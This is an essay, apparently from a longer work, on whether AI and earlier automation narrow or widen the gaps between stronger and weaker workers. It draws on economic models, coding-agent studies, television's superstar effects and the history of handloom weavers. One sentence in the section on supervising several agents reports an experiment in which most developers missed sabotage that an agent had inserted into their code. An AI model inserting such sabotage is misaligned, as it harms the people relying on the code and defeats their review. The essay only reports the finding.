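In Autor and Thompson's model, everyone who qualifies for a job does it equally well. In practice, some workers are better than others, and the best may not be the best at the tasks that remain after automation. A translator who is the best in her office because she looks up terms fastest loses that advantage once software looks them up, but one who is the best because she notices when a sentence sounds wrong keeps it.

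### A job with two tasks

The economists Seth Benzell and Kyle Myers work this out in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*. In the simplest version of their model, a job has two tasks, and a worker's output is the square root of the product of his or her skills at them:

output = √(skill at task 1 × skill at task 2)

A worker with skills of 4 and 9 at two tasks produces 6, while one with skills of 1 and 9 produces only 3, so a weak skill reduces what a strong one can produce. A machine can then do one of the tasks at a fixed level that is the same for everybody. Workers use it only if that level is above their own skill at the task. Unlike in *O-Ring Automation*, using the machine does not give them more time for the other task.

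Benzell and Myers measure inequality by subtracting the weaker worker's output from the stronger worker's. Shares of earnings depend on the ratio of the two outputs, so the tables below also give that ratio. We calculated the ratios and chose the specific skill levels, which Benzell and Myers represent with letters.

In the first example, the strong worker is better at both tasks, with skills of 4 and 8 against 1 and 2.

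| Machine for task 1 | Strong worker | Weak worker | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.66 | 1.41 | 4.24 | 4 |
| Level 4 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Level 16 | 11.31 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 2 |

A machine of level 4 is no better than the strong worker, who gains nothing from it, but it doubles the weak worker's output. Once the machine is better than both of them, further improvements raise both outputs in the same proportion, which adds more units to the larger one. The difference between their outputs falls at first and then grows, and it passes its original size when the machine reaches level 9, more than twice the strong worker's own skill. The ratio of their outputs falls from 4 to 2 and stays there however good the machine becomes. If both workers earned a fixed price per piece, the strong one's share of their combined pay would fall from 80 to 67 per cent and stay there.

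Benzell and Myers conclude from how the difference changes that an experiment that shows the gap narrowing today may show it widening with a better tool. In this example, this holds for the difference but not for the ratio.

### Skills that trade off

Suppose one illustrator draws at level 4 and colours at level 1, while another draws at level 1 and colours at level 2.

| Machine | Better at drawing | Better at colouring | Difference | Ratio |
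|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.59 | 1.41 |
| Colours at level 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Colours at level 8 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Draws at level 4 | 2.00 | 2.83 | −0.83 | 0.71 |
| Draws at level 16 | 4.00 | 5.66 | −1.66 | 0.71 |

Software that colours removes the one thing that held back the illustrator who draws well, whose output rises from 1.41 to 2 times the other illustrator's. Software that draws instead puts the other illustrator ahead, with 1.41 times the output of the one who draws well. The gap is the same size as before, but the two have changed places. Benzell and Myers warn that comparing the best and worst workers at two dates can miss such a swap, so researchers need to follow the same people over time.

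### How wide the remaining gap has to be

Once a machine is better than everyone at a task, everyone who uses it performs that task equally well. Let *g*₁ be the ratio of the strong worker's skill to the weak worker's at the automated task, and *g*₂ the same ratio at the other task. Automation changes the ratio of their outputs from √(*g*₁*g*₂) to √*g*₂. This ratio rises only if *g*₁ is below 1, meaning the strong worker was worse than the weak worker at the automated task.

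More generally, if the size of each worker's market doesn't change, automation concentrates earnings only when workers differ more at the remaining tasks than they did across the whole job. How easily this condition is met depends on how the tasks combine. Multiplying skills suits work in which one bad part spoils the whole. In other work, the hours spent on each task add up, and the condition can be met even if the strong worker is no worse than others at any task.

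For example, one woodcarver might take an hour to rough out a block and an hour to cut the detail, while a slower carver takes two hours and four. The fast carver finishes a piece in two hours and the slow one in six, so the fast one makes three times as many. If a machine does the roughing-out, they need one hour and four, so the fast one makes four times as many. With the same advantages (two to one in roughing-out and four to one in detail), the ratio in Benzell and Myers's formula would fall from 2.83 to 2.

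The claim that automation favours the best workers is more plausible where workers differ in speed than where they differ in the quality of each part. Even then, the effect is limited. If a tenth of the trade worked like the fast carver, everyone else worked like the slow one, and pay was proportional to output, automation would raise the top tenth's share of earnings from 25 to 31 per cent.

When machines take over more than one task, workers can differ in fewer ways. In Benzell and Myers's model, the gap in output between workers disappears if machines beat everyone at both tasks, and it closes fastest when the machines for the two tasks improve together. A tool that becomes excellent at one task but stays useless at the other can leave the gap wider than before. Since real jobs keep some work that machines can't do, the remaining gap comes from differences in how well people do that work.

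### Whether the same people are good at everything

The outcome therefore depends on the skill correlation, the degree to which workers who are good at one task in a job are also good at its other tasks. Benzell and Myers estimated one version of it from an American survey that records people's scores on the SAT, the university entrance test, and their later jobs. Across 1,618 people, the correlation between mathematical and verbal scores was 0.61, where 1 means the two always rise together and 0 means they are unrelated. It was close to 0.8 in professional and administrative services but only about 0.3 to 0.5 in legal services and the information sector. It was not negative in any industry or occupation.

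School subjects are a rough stand-in for the tasks of a craft. Benzell and Myers also review earlier research on broader abilities, where the pattern is less uniform. Correlations range from 0.1 to 0.7 between cognitive and social skills, from −0.4 to 0.1 between cognitive and manual skills, and from −0.6 to −0.4 between social and manual skills. In crafts that combine making things with dealing with customers, the people who are best at making things may therefore be worse than average at the tasks that remain if machines take over the making.

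Selection can also create a trade-off between skills within a firm where none exists in the wider population. Benzell and Myers show this by extending Kremer's O-ring theory. When firms gain by putting equally productive people together, everyone in a given firm has about the same overall output. A worker who is better than a colleague at one task must then be worse at the other, or one of them would be working for a better firm. Under perfect sorting, the correlation between the two skills is negative inside each firm, whatever it is in the population. Real firms sort people less neatly, but the result gives a reason why a tool might narrow the gap between workers in one company's trial and widen it in another's.

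### Trials with the first generation of tools

Benzell and Myers list ten studies of AI at work. Seven found that the gap between stronger and weaker workers narrowed, in advertising copy, legal work, coding, consulting, professional writing, customer support and taxi driving. Three found that it widened, in investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents at a large American software company. An AI assistant raised the agents' productivity by about 14 or 15 per cent on average. According to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise*, it raised the productivity of novice and low-skilled agents by 34 per cent and had minimal effects on the most experienced. In Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang's study of professional writing tasks, ChatGPT saved the less skilled writers the most time.

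The largest test on programmers was a set of trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer, in which the companies gave randomly chosen developers an AI coding assistant. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports an average gain of 26 per cent across 4,867 developers. Most of the gain went to junior developers, while seniors who knew their code well sped up little or not at all. But MIT Sloan reports that less experienced developers were also more likely to adopt the tool. The companies could randomise access but not use, so part of the difference may come from who used it.

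Who benefits also depends on what the AI does. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI that drafted advertisements made experts' work worse, while one that commented on the writer's own draft improved non-experts' work. In a design experiment, using AI to brainstorm made everyone more creative, but using it to execute the design helped only novices and slowed experts down.

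Two of the three studies that found the opposite are the experiments on Kenyan entrepreneurs and amateur investors that The Economist relied on. The third took place at a university debating competition. All three involve open-ended advice or analysis that people have to evaluate before acting on it.

Benzell and Myers assume that people never give a machine a task they would do better themselves. But some of the entrepreneurs got worse results with AI than without it, and management consultants who used GPT-4 on a problem beyond its abilities were 19 per cent less likely to reach a correct answer. In the table for the strong and weak workers, the strong worker produces 4 times as much as the weak one when both work by hand. If the weak worker mistakenly gives task 2 to a machine of level 1, his output drops from 1.41 to 1, and the strong worker then produces 5.66 times as much. People therefore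 also differ in how well they judge when to trust a tool. Benzell and Myers note that this skill could alter their predictions, especially if people who are better at it tend to be worse at the other skills.

The tools tested in these trials are now out of date. Quispe and Xu (2026) point out in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* that the experiments tested programs that complete a line of code or answer a question. The person still had to read the suggestion, fit it in and run it. Coding agents, which reached the mass market between November 2024 and May 2025, open and edit files, run tests, read the errors and try again. On SWE-bench, a test that asks an AI to fix real faults in software projects, the best model fixed about 2 per cent in late 2023. By May 2025, the best model fixed more than 70 per cent on a version of the test that people had checked.

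In Benzell and Myers's terms, the early assistants were better than the weakest workers but worse than the best. If workers who are good at one task tend to be good at the others, the gap between them narrows at this stage. Agents may since have become better than many strong programmers at writing code, and the remaining work is deciding what to build and checking the result.

### Skill that lasts without the tool

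Workers who catch up with the help of a tool may not have become more skilled, but some do learn from it. In the customer-support study, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster during outages than they had before it arrived. Similarly, Yao recounts that training against computers raised chess players' ratings by about 11 points a year. Most of the gain went to lower-rated players, and the ratings of those at world-champion level stayed flat.

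A chess computer, though, replaces the opponent and leaves the player to do the thinking, whereas a coding assistant can do the whole exercise for the learner. In a randomised trial, Anthropic found that developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well afterwards than those who learned it without. Participants who asked the AI for explanations still learned the library, but those who had it write or fix the code scored far lower. They chose how to use the AI themselves, so the gap in scores may partly reflect differences between the participants.

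Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, but looked for likely signs of it, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs after ChatGPT's release gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference equal to 6 per cent of the average gain. Among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI, the association was smaller and could be due to chance. Those who entered these contests in the AI era and had moved furthest towards this style of practice tended to be on higher-scoring teams, though that link is only borderline significant (p = 0.055).

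One interpretation is that the strongest learners practise with AI while weaker ones let it do the work, which would widen the gap in unaided skill. Google's trial with patent lawyers was consistent with this. But experienced people can lose skill too. Yao cites a study of doctors who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Afterwards, the share of their examinations without AI in which they found a growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

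### Coding agents and experience

Some recent evidence suggests that experienced programmers gain more from AI. Daniotti et al. (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Among senior developers, using AI for 29 per cent of new functions, the American average, was associated with 6.2 per cent more contributions than using none. Early-career developers showed no significant gain, although newcomers used AI for 37 per cent of their code, compared with 27 per cent for the most experienced. The researchers suggest that senior developers are quicker to spot AI's mistakes.

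An increase of 6.2 per cent would turn a two-to-one lead into about 2.1 to one. Although the study was published recently, its data end in 2024, before most developers had agents.

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied coding agents directly, using data on tens of thousands of users of the code editor Cursor. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, an article by Schulz on Cursor's own site, reports that companies merged 39 per cent more changes into their software after the agent became the default, and that experienced developers wrote more plans before starting. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code at a 6 per cent higher rate. With autocomplete, less experienced developers had accepted more. But a developer who accepts more code doesn't necessarily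 produce more of value.

Experienced developers also seem to check more carefully. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, examined 9,427 sets of changes that agents wrote for open-source projects up to August 2025. Occasional contributors were more likely than a project's main developers to merge an agent's work without running any automated tests. However, an occasional contributor to one project may be an expert on another.

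Other studies find larger effects among people with less experience of some kind. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026 and compared people who adopted AI tools with similar people a year earlier. Commits, or saved changes to code, rose by 40 per cent with autocomplete, by 140 per cent once developers also had an agent working beside them, and by 180 per cent with an agent that works alone. The gains were larger for less active developers, some of whom may be skilled but do most of their work elsewhere.

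Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 developers around the time they first used the agent Claude Code. In the month they adopted it, the average number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from 0.9. Specialists in a few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active generalists. This fits the idea that agents make knowledge of a particular language less scarce, though some developers may have installed the agent because they had already decided on a project in an unfamiliar language.

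Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the remaining work. It analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions on what to do, and the agent made about 80 per cent of those on how to do it. An AI model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise by how well they understood the problem, so an accountant who can't program but knows exactly what a reconciliation script must check counts as an expert.

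| User's understanding of the problem | Sessions with verified success | Sessions with at least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate or higher | 28–33% | 91–92% |

Verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4 per cent of the time and experts 15 per cent. Novices' troubled sessions ended in failure with no code written 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. A background in programming mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and people in other jobs 29 per cent.

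If these figures reflect skill at directing an agent, they suggest that many competent people in the trade do almost equally well. If a few masters were far ahead of the rest, the biggest step would be at the top. But the measure may understate what masters can do. Anthropic compared sessions of similar estimated value, which is the fair way to isolate understanding but leaves out any advantage that experts gain by taking on more valuable work. Experts also got more from each instruction. For similar work, each of the four steps from novice to expert went with 9 per cent more actions by the agent and 13 per cent more text, or roughly 40 and 60 per cent more over all four steps.

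Another weakness of the ratings is that the model scored both the user's understanding and the session's success from the same transcript, so a smooth session may make its user look knowledgeable. The data also end seven months before the release of Claude Fable 5.2, a far more capable agent.

Experience with the tool is a separate advantage. Anthropic (2026) also found that people who had used its chatbot for at least six months succeeded about 4 percentage points more often than newer users with similar requests. People who got poor results may have stopped using it, which would exaggerate the effect. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), an agent didn't help robotics engineers finish more tasks or work faster on two trial days, and unfamiliarity with agents was a major reason. Code quality was also worse with the agent, but the gap shrank between the first day and the second.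 The agent helped most with highly repetitive code that the engineers could specify exactly.

These studies count different outcomes (commits, merged changes, accepted code or successful sessions), so their results can differ without contradicting each other. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed the research on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used five. Positive results were more common when researchers asked people how they felt than when they measured output.

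### Output in a trial and pay in a market

Even a perfect measure of output wouldn't show what happens to earnings. Benzell and Myers stress that trials hold the workforce and the content of the job fixed, and both can change once everyone has the tool.

People who are not in the trial may enter the trade. In the example with the strong and weak workers, someone with skills of 0.25 and 2 who can earn the equivalent of 1 in another job would produce 0.71 by hand, and so stays out of the trade. With a machine of level 4 at task 1, the same person produces 2.83, as much as the weak worker already in the trade. A trial among the existing workers would show no effect on the strong one, because his output stays at 5.66, but in the market newcomers would push down the price of what he makes.

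The output that researchers count may also differ greatly from what customers pay for. Demirer and colleagues found that developers using all three kinds of AI tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits, but published only 1.3 times as many releases. More new apps appeared in the main app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. The researchers attribute the shrinking gains between code and releases to steps that still need people, such as review. They estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.25, where zero means neither can replace the other at all. A junior developer who doubles their commits hasn't doubled the amount of software people use, and the senior developers who review those commits may become the bottleneck.

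Daniotti et al. note that AI may also lower the market price of code, which would save buyers money and reduce programmers' profits.

Buyers also can't always tell who is better. Yao refers to research suggesting that work done with AI reveals less about a person's skill. If a weak programmer's portfolio looks much like a strong one's, employers have less reason to pay the strong one more, at least until they have watched both work for a while.

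### People with different mixes of skill

In a real market, people also choose jobs that suit them, and Freund and Mann build their model around that choice. In the model, each worker has a separate skill level for each of 38 kinds of task, and each occupation requires a particular mix of those tasks. When a machine takes over one task, workers divide the time they spent on it proportionally among the others.

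For example, two lawyers might each spend half the day on documents and half with clients. One has a skill of 9 at documents and 4 with clients, and the other has the reverse, so by the square-root formula each produces 6. If software takes over the documents, both spend the whole day with clients. Leaving aside gains they share, the lawyer who is better with clients now produces 9 and the other 4. This gap comes from a difference in client skill that the opposite difference in document skill had offset.

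The people most skilled at an automated task often already work in the occupations that depend on it, as the financial clerks do in Freund and Mann's projection. A craft's current leaders are therefore unlikely to all stay ahead after a machine takes over its defining task, even if the gap between first and last remains just as wide. In the projection, the largest gains go to newcomers who had been put off by record-keeping.

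Freund and Mann infer people's skills from their pay and job choices. Suppose economists need to code and write, while software engineers only need to code. If someone has held both jobs, Freund and Mann can infer her coding skill from her pay as an engineer, and then her writing skill from her pay as an economist. If she has only ever been an economist, they can put an upper limit on her coding skill because she didn't choose engineering. They used a language model to estimate how workers in each job divide their time among tasks. By its estimates, only 2 per cent of occupations have a task that takes up more than half the day.

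They also found that people's skill varies more at the tasks language models can take over than at those industrial robots took over. Automating a task at which skill varies widely removes a large source of inequality among the people who used to do it. This narrows the gap between them if the people who were better at that task were also better at the rest of the job, and can widen it if they were worse at the rest.

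## Whether one worker can serve many more customers

Workers who are much better at the remaining tasks rarely earn most of a craft's pay unless they also sell to far more customers than their colleagues. Rosen's theory predicts this concentration of customers and pay where serving another customer costs almost nothing and less talented workers are poor substitutes. The cleanest test of the theory comes from American television in the 1940s and 1950s.

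### What television did to entertainers' pay

Before television, a live show reached 1,165 people on average, while the median early television station could reach about 75,000 households. In *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, Koenig (2021) studied how this larger reach affected the pay of actors, musicians, dancers, athletes and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets, using American censuses from 1940 to 1970.

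Early television stations filmed shows live near their antennas, because they had no good way to relay them to other cities and recordings looked poor. A new station therefore gave local entertainers a bigger audience. The Federal Communications Commission, which licensed the stations, ranked places by features such as population and distance from the nearest antenna, not by how well local entertainers were doing. So comparing places that had a station with places still waiting for one works much like an experiment.

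Two chance events make the comparison more convincing. In 1948 the commission found an error in its calculations of interference between stations and stopped issuing licences until 1952. Top entertainers' pay did not rise in the places that narrowly missed out, so the increase elsewhere would not have happened without a station. After videotape arrived in 1956, filming moved to Los Angeles and New York, and local stations no longer affected local top pay. Koenig gives the example of Korla Pandit, an organist with his own show on a Los Angeles station, who by the 1960s was reportedly teaching piano again and playing at shopping mall openings.

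| Entertainers | Change when television arrived |
|---|---|
| Number among the best-paid 1% of all American workers | Roughly doubled |
| Income share of the top 0.1% of entertainers | Nearly doubled |
| Income share of the top 1% | Up 57% |
| Income share of the top 10% | Up about 25% |
| Number in fairly well-paid jobs (75th to 90th percentile of US pay) | Down about 50% |
| Total number of jobs | Down about 13% |

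The job losses occurred wherever people could watch television, including places without a studio. Television seems to have drawn audiences away from live shows. Once it arrived, county fairs took in less money from grandstand shows, while sales of candy and rides held up.

These figures support Rosen's prediction, but they give only the change in the top earners' shares, not the final level. For example, if the top tenth had earned 40 per cent of all entertainers' pay, an increase of a quarter would have raised their share to 50 per cent. The income shares also depend on an assumption about how pay is distributed among the top earners, because many local samples contained few entertainers.

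Pay rose much less than audiences did. A new station nearly trebled the audience of the largest local shows, and pay at the 99th percentile rose by about 20 per cent. Koenig estimates an elasticity of 0.17, so an audience ten times as large raises top pay by about half. Koenig's draft also gives a 34-fold increase in top pay from a 200-fold increase in audiences over the twentieth century, but that figure comes from multiplying 200 by 0.17. With an elasticity of 0.17, top pay would have risen to only about two and a half times its original level, far short of the actual fifty-fold increase.

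Stars received about a fifth of the extra revenue that their shows brought in, and stations kept much of the rest. Top pay rose sharply only where stations competed for the same performers, and it hardly rose where only one station operated. A craft worker who can reach a huge market only through a single platform or employer may likewise see little increase in pay.

### Copying a performance and automating a task

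Television let entertainers reach more people with an evening's work, without automating the performance itself. The stations mostly hired performers who were already successful. Of the future television stars whom Koenig traced in the 1940 census, about 60 per cent were already in the top tenth of earners.

Automating part of a craft does something else: it shortens each job. If machines take over a fraction *a* of the hours that a customer requires, one worker can serve

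1 / (1 − *a*)

times as many customers. Automating half the work doubles the number, and automating 90 per cent multiplies it by ten. Going from 1,165 people to 75,000 households is a 64-fold increase, so a worker would need machines to take over more than 98 per cent of the hours to match it. And as with the carving machine, the other workers can use it too.

Automation can therefore produce superstars in two ways. It can let workers sell copies of work they once had to redo for each buyer, as the phonograph did for singers. It can also take over so much of each job that one worker has time to serve most of the market.

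Much software already met the first condition before AI, because an extra copy of a program cost almost nothing to make. AI makes programs cheaper to develop. This does little to help the best programmers reach more customers, but it lets more people sell competing products.

### Crafts that can reach everyone, and crafts that can't

| Work | What one more customer requires | How far the best worker can reach |
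|---|---|---|
| A game, typeface, stock image or recorded song | Almost nothing | The whole market |
| A translated novel | Another printed or digital copy | Everyone who reads that language |
| A translated contract, a commissioned illustration, a program for one firm | A new brief, new work and new checks, though machines can do much of the work | Several times as many clients as before |
| A fitted suit | Measuring, cutting, sewing and fittings | Somewhat more clients, if machines cut and sew |
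| A repaired roof | A visit and hours on the roof | The surrounding district |

The number of customers one worker can serve varies within crafts as well as between them. An illustrator can sell prints to thousands of strangers or draw one book cover for one publisher. Most software engineers work inside firms that don't sell software, according to *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. Their programs serve one employer, so even though software is easy to copy, a better programmer elsewhere can't win that employer's work by copying an existing program.

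Roof repair also doesn't meet Rosen's other condition, because two ordinary roofers can usually fix what one excellent roofer can, and most owners only want the leak to stop.

Customers may also make their own software instead of buying copies. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that the number of developer accounts on GitHub grew by 13.7 million in one quarter, compared with an average of 5.9 million a quarter in 2023 and 2024. If a shop owner can have an agent write a stock-keeping program that suits the shop exactly, the firm with the best general program loses a buyer, even though copying its program costs nothing. New accounts don't show how much usable software people are making, though. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* predicts that amateurs won't displace professionals, noting that enthusiasts said the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL would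 let them do so.

### How sales divide on a digital marketplace

When copying a product costs nothing, many sellers can end up earning very little, as on Steam, the main online shop for PC games. OpenCritic's *Only 8% Of Steam Games Gross Over $100 Thousand* (2025) estimates that, of the games released there in 2025, about 40 per cent had not earned back Steam's $100 listing fee, 66 per cent had earned less than $1,000, and 8 per cent had earned more than $100,000.

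These figures imply a minimum for the top games' share of revenue. 80.lv, a website for game developers, counts about 19,000 new games that year, and OpenCritic gives estimated revenue of $4.7 billion. Even if every game in the bottom 66 per cent had earned the full $1,000, and every game in the next 26 per cent the full $100,000, their total would have been about $0.5 billion. The top 8 per cent therefore took at least 89 per cent of the money, assuming the $4.7 billion covers only that year's releases. It probably does, since Steam as a whole took in about $16 billion.

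A few games take most of the sales, but that doesn't mean a few workers take most of the earnings. The most successful games often come from large studios, which pay wages to hundreds of people, while many of the failures are one person's hobby. The sales figures are also estimates from an algorithm, because Steam doesn't publish them.

AI did not create this pattern. In 2024, 44 per cent of new games received fewer than ten reviews and 7 per cent received more than 500. 80.lv reports that the overall distribution has stayed much the same while the number of releases has grown enormously. Most of the growth has been in games that hardly anyone plays. 80.lv's *Analysts Report Drop in Game Revenue on Steam* gives estimates that total revenue from new games in 2025 was the lowest in recent years. Making games easier to produce seems to have added sellers who earn little, without adding much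 spending.

Comparable figures for handmade goods are hard to find, but the time each piece takes rules out a similar result. A potter who spends ten hours on each piece makes fewer than 200 a year. If she becomes famous, she can charge more for each piece, but she can't make enough to serve the other potters' customers.

### One person directing many machines

Many crafts fall between the game and the pot. Each client needs new work, but machines can do a growing share of it, so the number of customers the best worker can serve depends on how many machines one person can direct.

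For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers at Microsoft Research who run several coding agents at once. Running three at a time was most common. One person had sent small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud, but nobody else had run more than eight. Participants missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which agent was doing what.

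The number is so low because agents need a person's attention. Suppose that for each piece, an agent works alone for *t* minutes and then needs *c* minutes of attention. One person can keep 1 + *t*/*c* agents busy. If *t* is 20 and *c* is 10, that is three agents, which together finish six pieces an hour. If the agents work twice as fast but need the same amount of attention, the person can keep only two busy, and they still finish six pieces an hour. Once the person's time is full, output rises only if each piece needs less attention. Ide and Talamàs's model has the same kind of limit, since the top expert's pay depends on how long it takes to answer a question.

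Checking takes up much of that attention. Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute and that a focused person reads 20 to 40. At the middle of those ranges, a person would need nearly six hours to read what one agent writes in an hour. Developers who run several agents therefore can't be reading all the code, which is risky. In one experiment that Long and colleagues describe, 94 per cent of more than 100 developers failed to notice sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code.

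Better tools help with some of this. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that tracks the agents and flags the ones that need attention. In a trial with 16 developers, it raised the number of small tasks completed per hour by 63 per cent and let people supervise about one more agent at peak. But the developers didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents.

Strong workers also spend time on other people's output. Scientific American reports that engineers help colleagues finish code that AI left incomplete, and that poor AI-written contributions take up the main developers' time on some open-source projects. This can make the best programmers more valuable to an employer but leave them less time for their own customers.

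Deciding what to make also takes time. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* cites research from before coding agents which found that developers spent 9 to 61 per cent of their time writing code, depending on the study. By the formula above, making that part instant would let one developer serve between 1.1 and 2.6 times as many clients. The rest of the job includes finding out what users need, testing the result and taking responsibility when it fails. Agents now do some of the testing and debugging too, so the increase could now exceed 2.6 times.

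McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, point out that rules in fields such as law and medicine require a licensed person to answer for the work even if AI does it. Under these rules, a lawyer can use AI to take on more clients, but each one adds to what that lawyer may have to answer for. Lawmakers could relax the rules, so this limit depends on politics as much as on technology.

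### One developer in place of four

*One Developer Is All You Need* gives the most detailed account of one person doing a team's work. In August and September 2025, a single engineer built a digital signature service at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. One AI agent drafted requirements and another turned them into detailed specifications. The engineer wrote the central business logic with a third agent, reviewing each step. A fourth wrote the routine parts on its own.

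The bank had planned for four people to take eighteen weeks, but the engineer took nine, using an eighth of the planned labour. Staffing cost fell from 492,000 reais to 60,000, excluding 5,000 to 7,000 for the AI tools. The gain was somewhat smaller when measured against the squad's past output. The four had previously delivered four or five features in twelve weeks, while the engineer delivered five in nine, or five to seven times as much per person per week. Reviewers found one defect before release, and none had appeared afterwards.

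The engineer still needed an accessibility specialist and other reviewers to approve the work. The time to finish a piece of work stayed between 15 and 20 days even as output rose, because it depended on those approvals.

The evidence also comes from a single project, and the engineer studied was one of the paper's authors. The 2025 agents it used are now out of date, so an engineer might achieve more today. But the paper identifies a limit that better agents may not remove. The engineer had worked at the bank for four years and knew how its older systems behaved, including rules that nobody had written down. When a specification left out one of those rules, the agents broke it, and fixing the error took longer than writing a fuller specification would have.

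Such knowledge lets an engineer replace three colleagues but not serve a hundred banks, because the engineer would lack it at the next bank. Few engineers have the necessary breadth, and the project would have stalled if this engineer had fallen ill, so the paper recommends pairs of engineers with a part-time product specialist. It doesn't report whether the engineer's pay rose. The bank saved the money and, like a lone television station, didn't need to share it unless another employer wanted the same person.

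### Buyers who pay for handwork

Some customers want the maker's time as well as the product. McGurk and Khachaturov call the extra amount these customers pay a human-provenance premium, and expect it to grow as AI fills markets with cheap substitutes. They cite experiments in which people valued products more when they were labeled "handmade", and valued identical pictures more when told a human had made them. In auctions run by Mandel and Imas, people bid less for art they believed involved AI, and even slight involvement lowered the value a great deal.

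If buyers behave that way outside experiments, a maker who used AI to serve ten times as many customers would lose much of the premium. A maker who wanted to keep it could sell only what one person has time to make by hand. Makers could hide their use of AI, so McGurk and Khachaturov want reliable ways to verify human work. They also concede that there is little evidence from real markets. Cara, a portfolio site for artists, bans AI-generated images, but nobody has shown that its members can keep charging more.

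The number of makers who can stay in work depends on how many handmade pieces buyers still want. Suppose 1,000 furniture makers earn 40,000 a year each, and factories then offer similar tables for much less. One buyer in twenty still wants a handmade table and will pay three times the old price. Ignoring the cost of wood, those buyers keep 50 makers busy at 120,000 each. The other 950 lose their customers, and the craft's total pay falls from 40 million to 6 million. If the 950 compete for the remaining orders, the price drops back unless buyers insist on particular makers.

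McGurk and Khachaturov accept that the premium might be large for each item and still support few livelihoods. They add that in many trades industrialisation lowered hand workers' earnings instead of giving them a premium. Mechanical watches are the best-known exception. They think AI may differ because it also competes in art and other goods that people value for who made them. Even where a premium lasts, it doesn't let one maker serve many more customers, as television does for a performer. The fifty remaining table makers, a twentieth of the original number, receive all the pay for handmade tables, but even the most admired of them can build only so many a year.

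## What happened to earnings in crafts that were mechanised

The fifty table makers are invented, but several real crafts have faced the same kind of competition. Wage books, union pay scales and government inquiries record part of what happened, so the crafts can be compared by how many workers stayed, what the best and the ordinary ones earned, and who took the new jobs.

### Cotton weavers with handlooms

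Around 1770 a cotton weaver in Lancashire earned about as much as a building labourer. Spinning machines then made yarn cheap and plentiful, but it could still only be woven on handlooms, usually in cottages. According to Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, weavers' pay rose sharply from the late 1790s and stayed above a labourer's for most of the next twenty years, reaching two or three times as much at its highest. The number of handloom weavers peaked at nearly 250,000 around 1810 to 1820.

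Power looms were at first slower than the hand weavers they replaced. A good hand weaver sent the shuttle across the loom about 100 times a minute, but setting up the loom and mending broken threads took a third of the working day, so the average was about 65. The first profitable power loom, which William Horrocks of Stockport patented in 1803, averaged 35.

| Loom | Effective passes of the shuttle per minute |
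|---|---|
| Handloom, good weaver | 65 |
| Horrocks's power loom, 1803 | 35 |
| Power looms around 1820 | about 65 |
| Richard Roberts's loom, 1822 | about 76 |
| Power looms in 1836 | about 100 |
| Kenworthy and Bullough's loom, 1842 | about 130 |
| Power looms in 1860 | 200 |

Horrocks's loom could compete with hand weaving because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women to work it for less than hand weavers then earned. A second machine stiffened the yarn with flour paste before it went on the loom, which saved so much preparation that one weaver and an assistant could tend two looms. Hand weavers' high pay also helped the loom compete, and Allen treats it as the reason people perfected such a machine.

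Hand weavers' weekly pay fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to 8s 3d in 1820 and 6s 3d in 1830 (a shilling was 12 pence). These figures come from a series that the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910, which Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) use in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. Pay in the cotton factories stayed near 10 shillings from 1806 to 1820. Over the same period, the number of hand weavers rose from 184,000 to 240,000. The craft's total weekly pay (weekly pay multiplied by the number of weavers) therefore fell from about £184,000 to £99,000, while 56,000 more people shared it.

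Acemoglu and Johnson link this collapse to the power loom, but their own figures fit that explanation badly before 1820. Britain had about 14,150 power looms that year. If each ran at 65 passes a minute for 80 hours a week, the hours that *The Cotton Trade in England* gives for a mill at Hyde, near Manchester, in 1814, together they would have done the work of about 24,000 hand weavers. That assumes Allen's 47½-hour week for hand weavers, and it amounts to a tenth of the trade. Cheaper competition can lower prices before it takes many customers, but a tenth of the output seems too little to explain pay falling by more than half.

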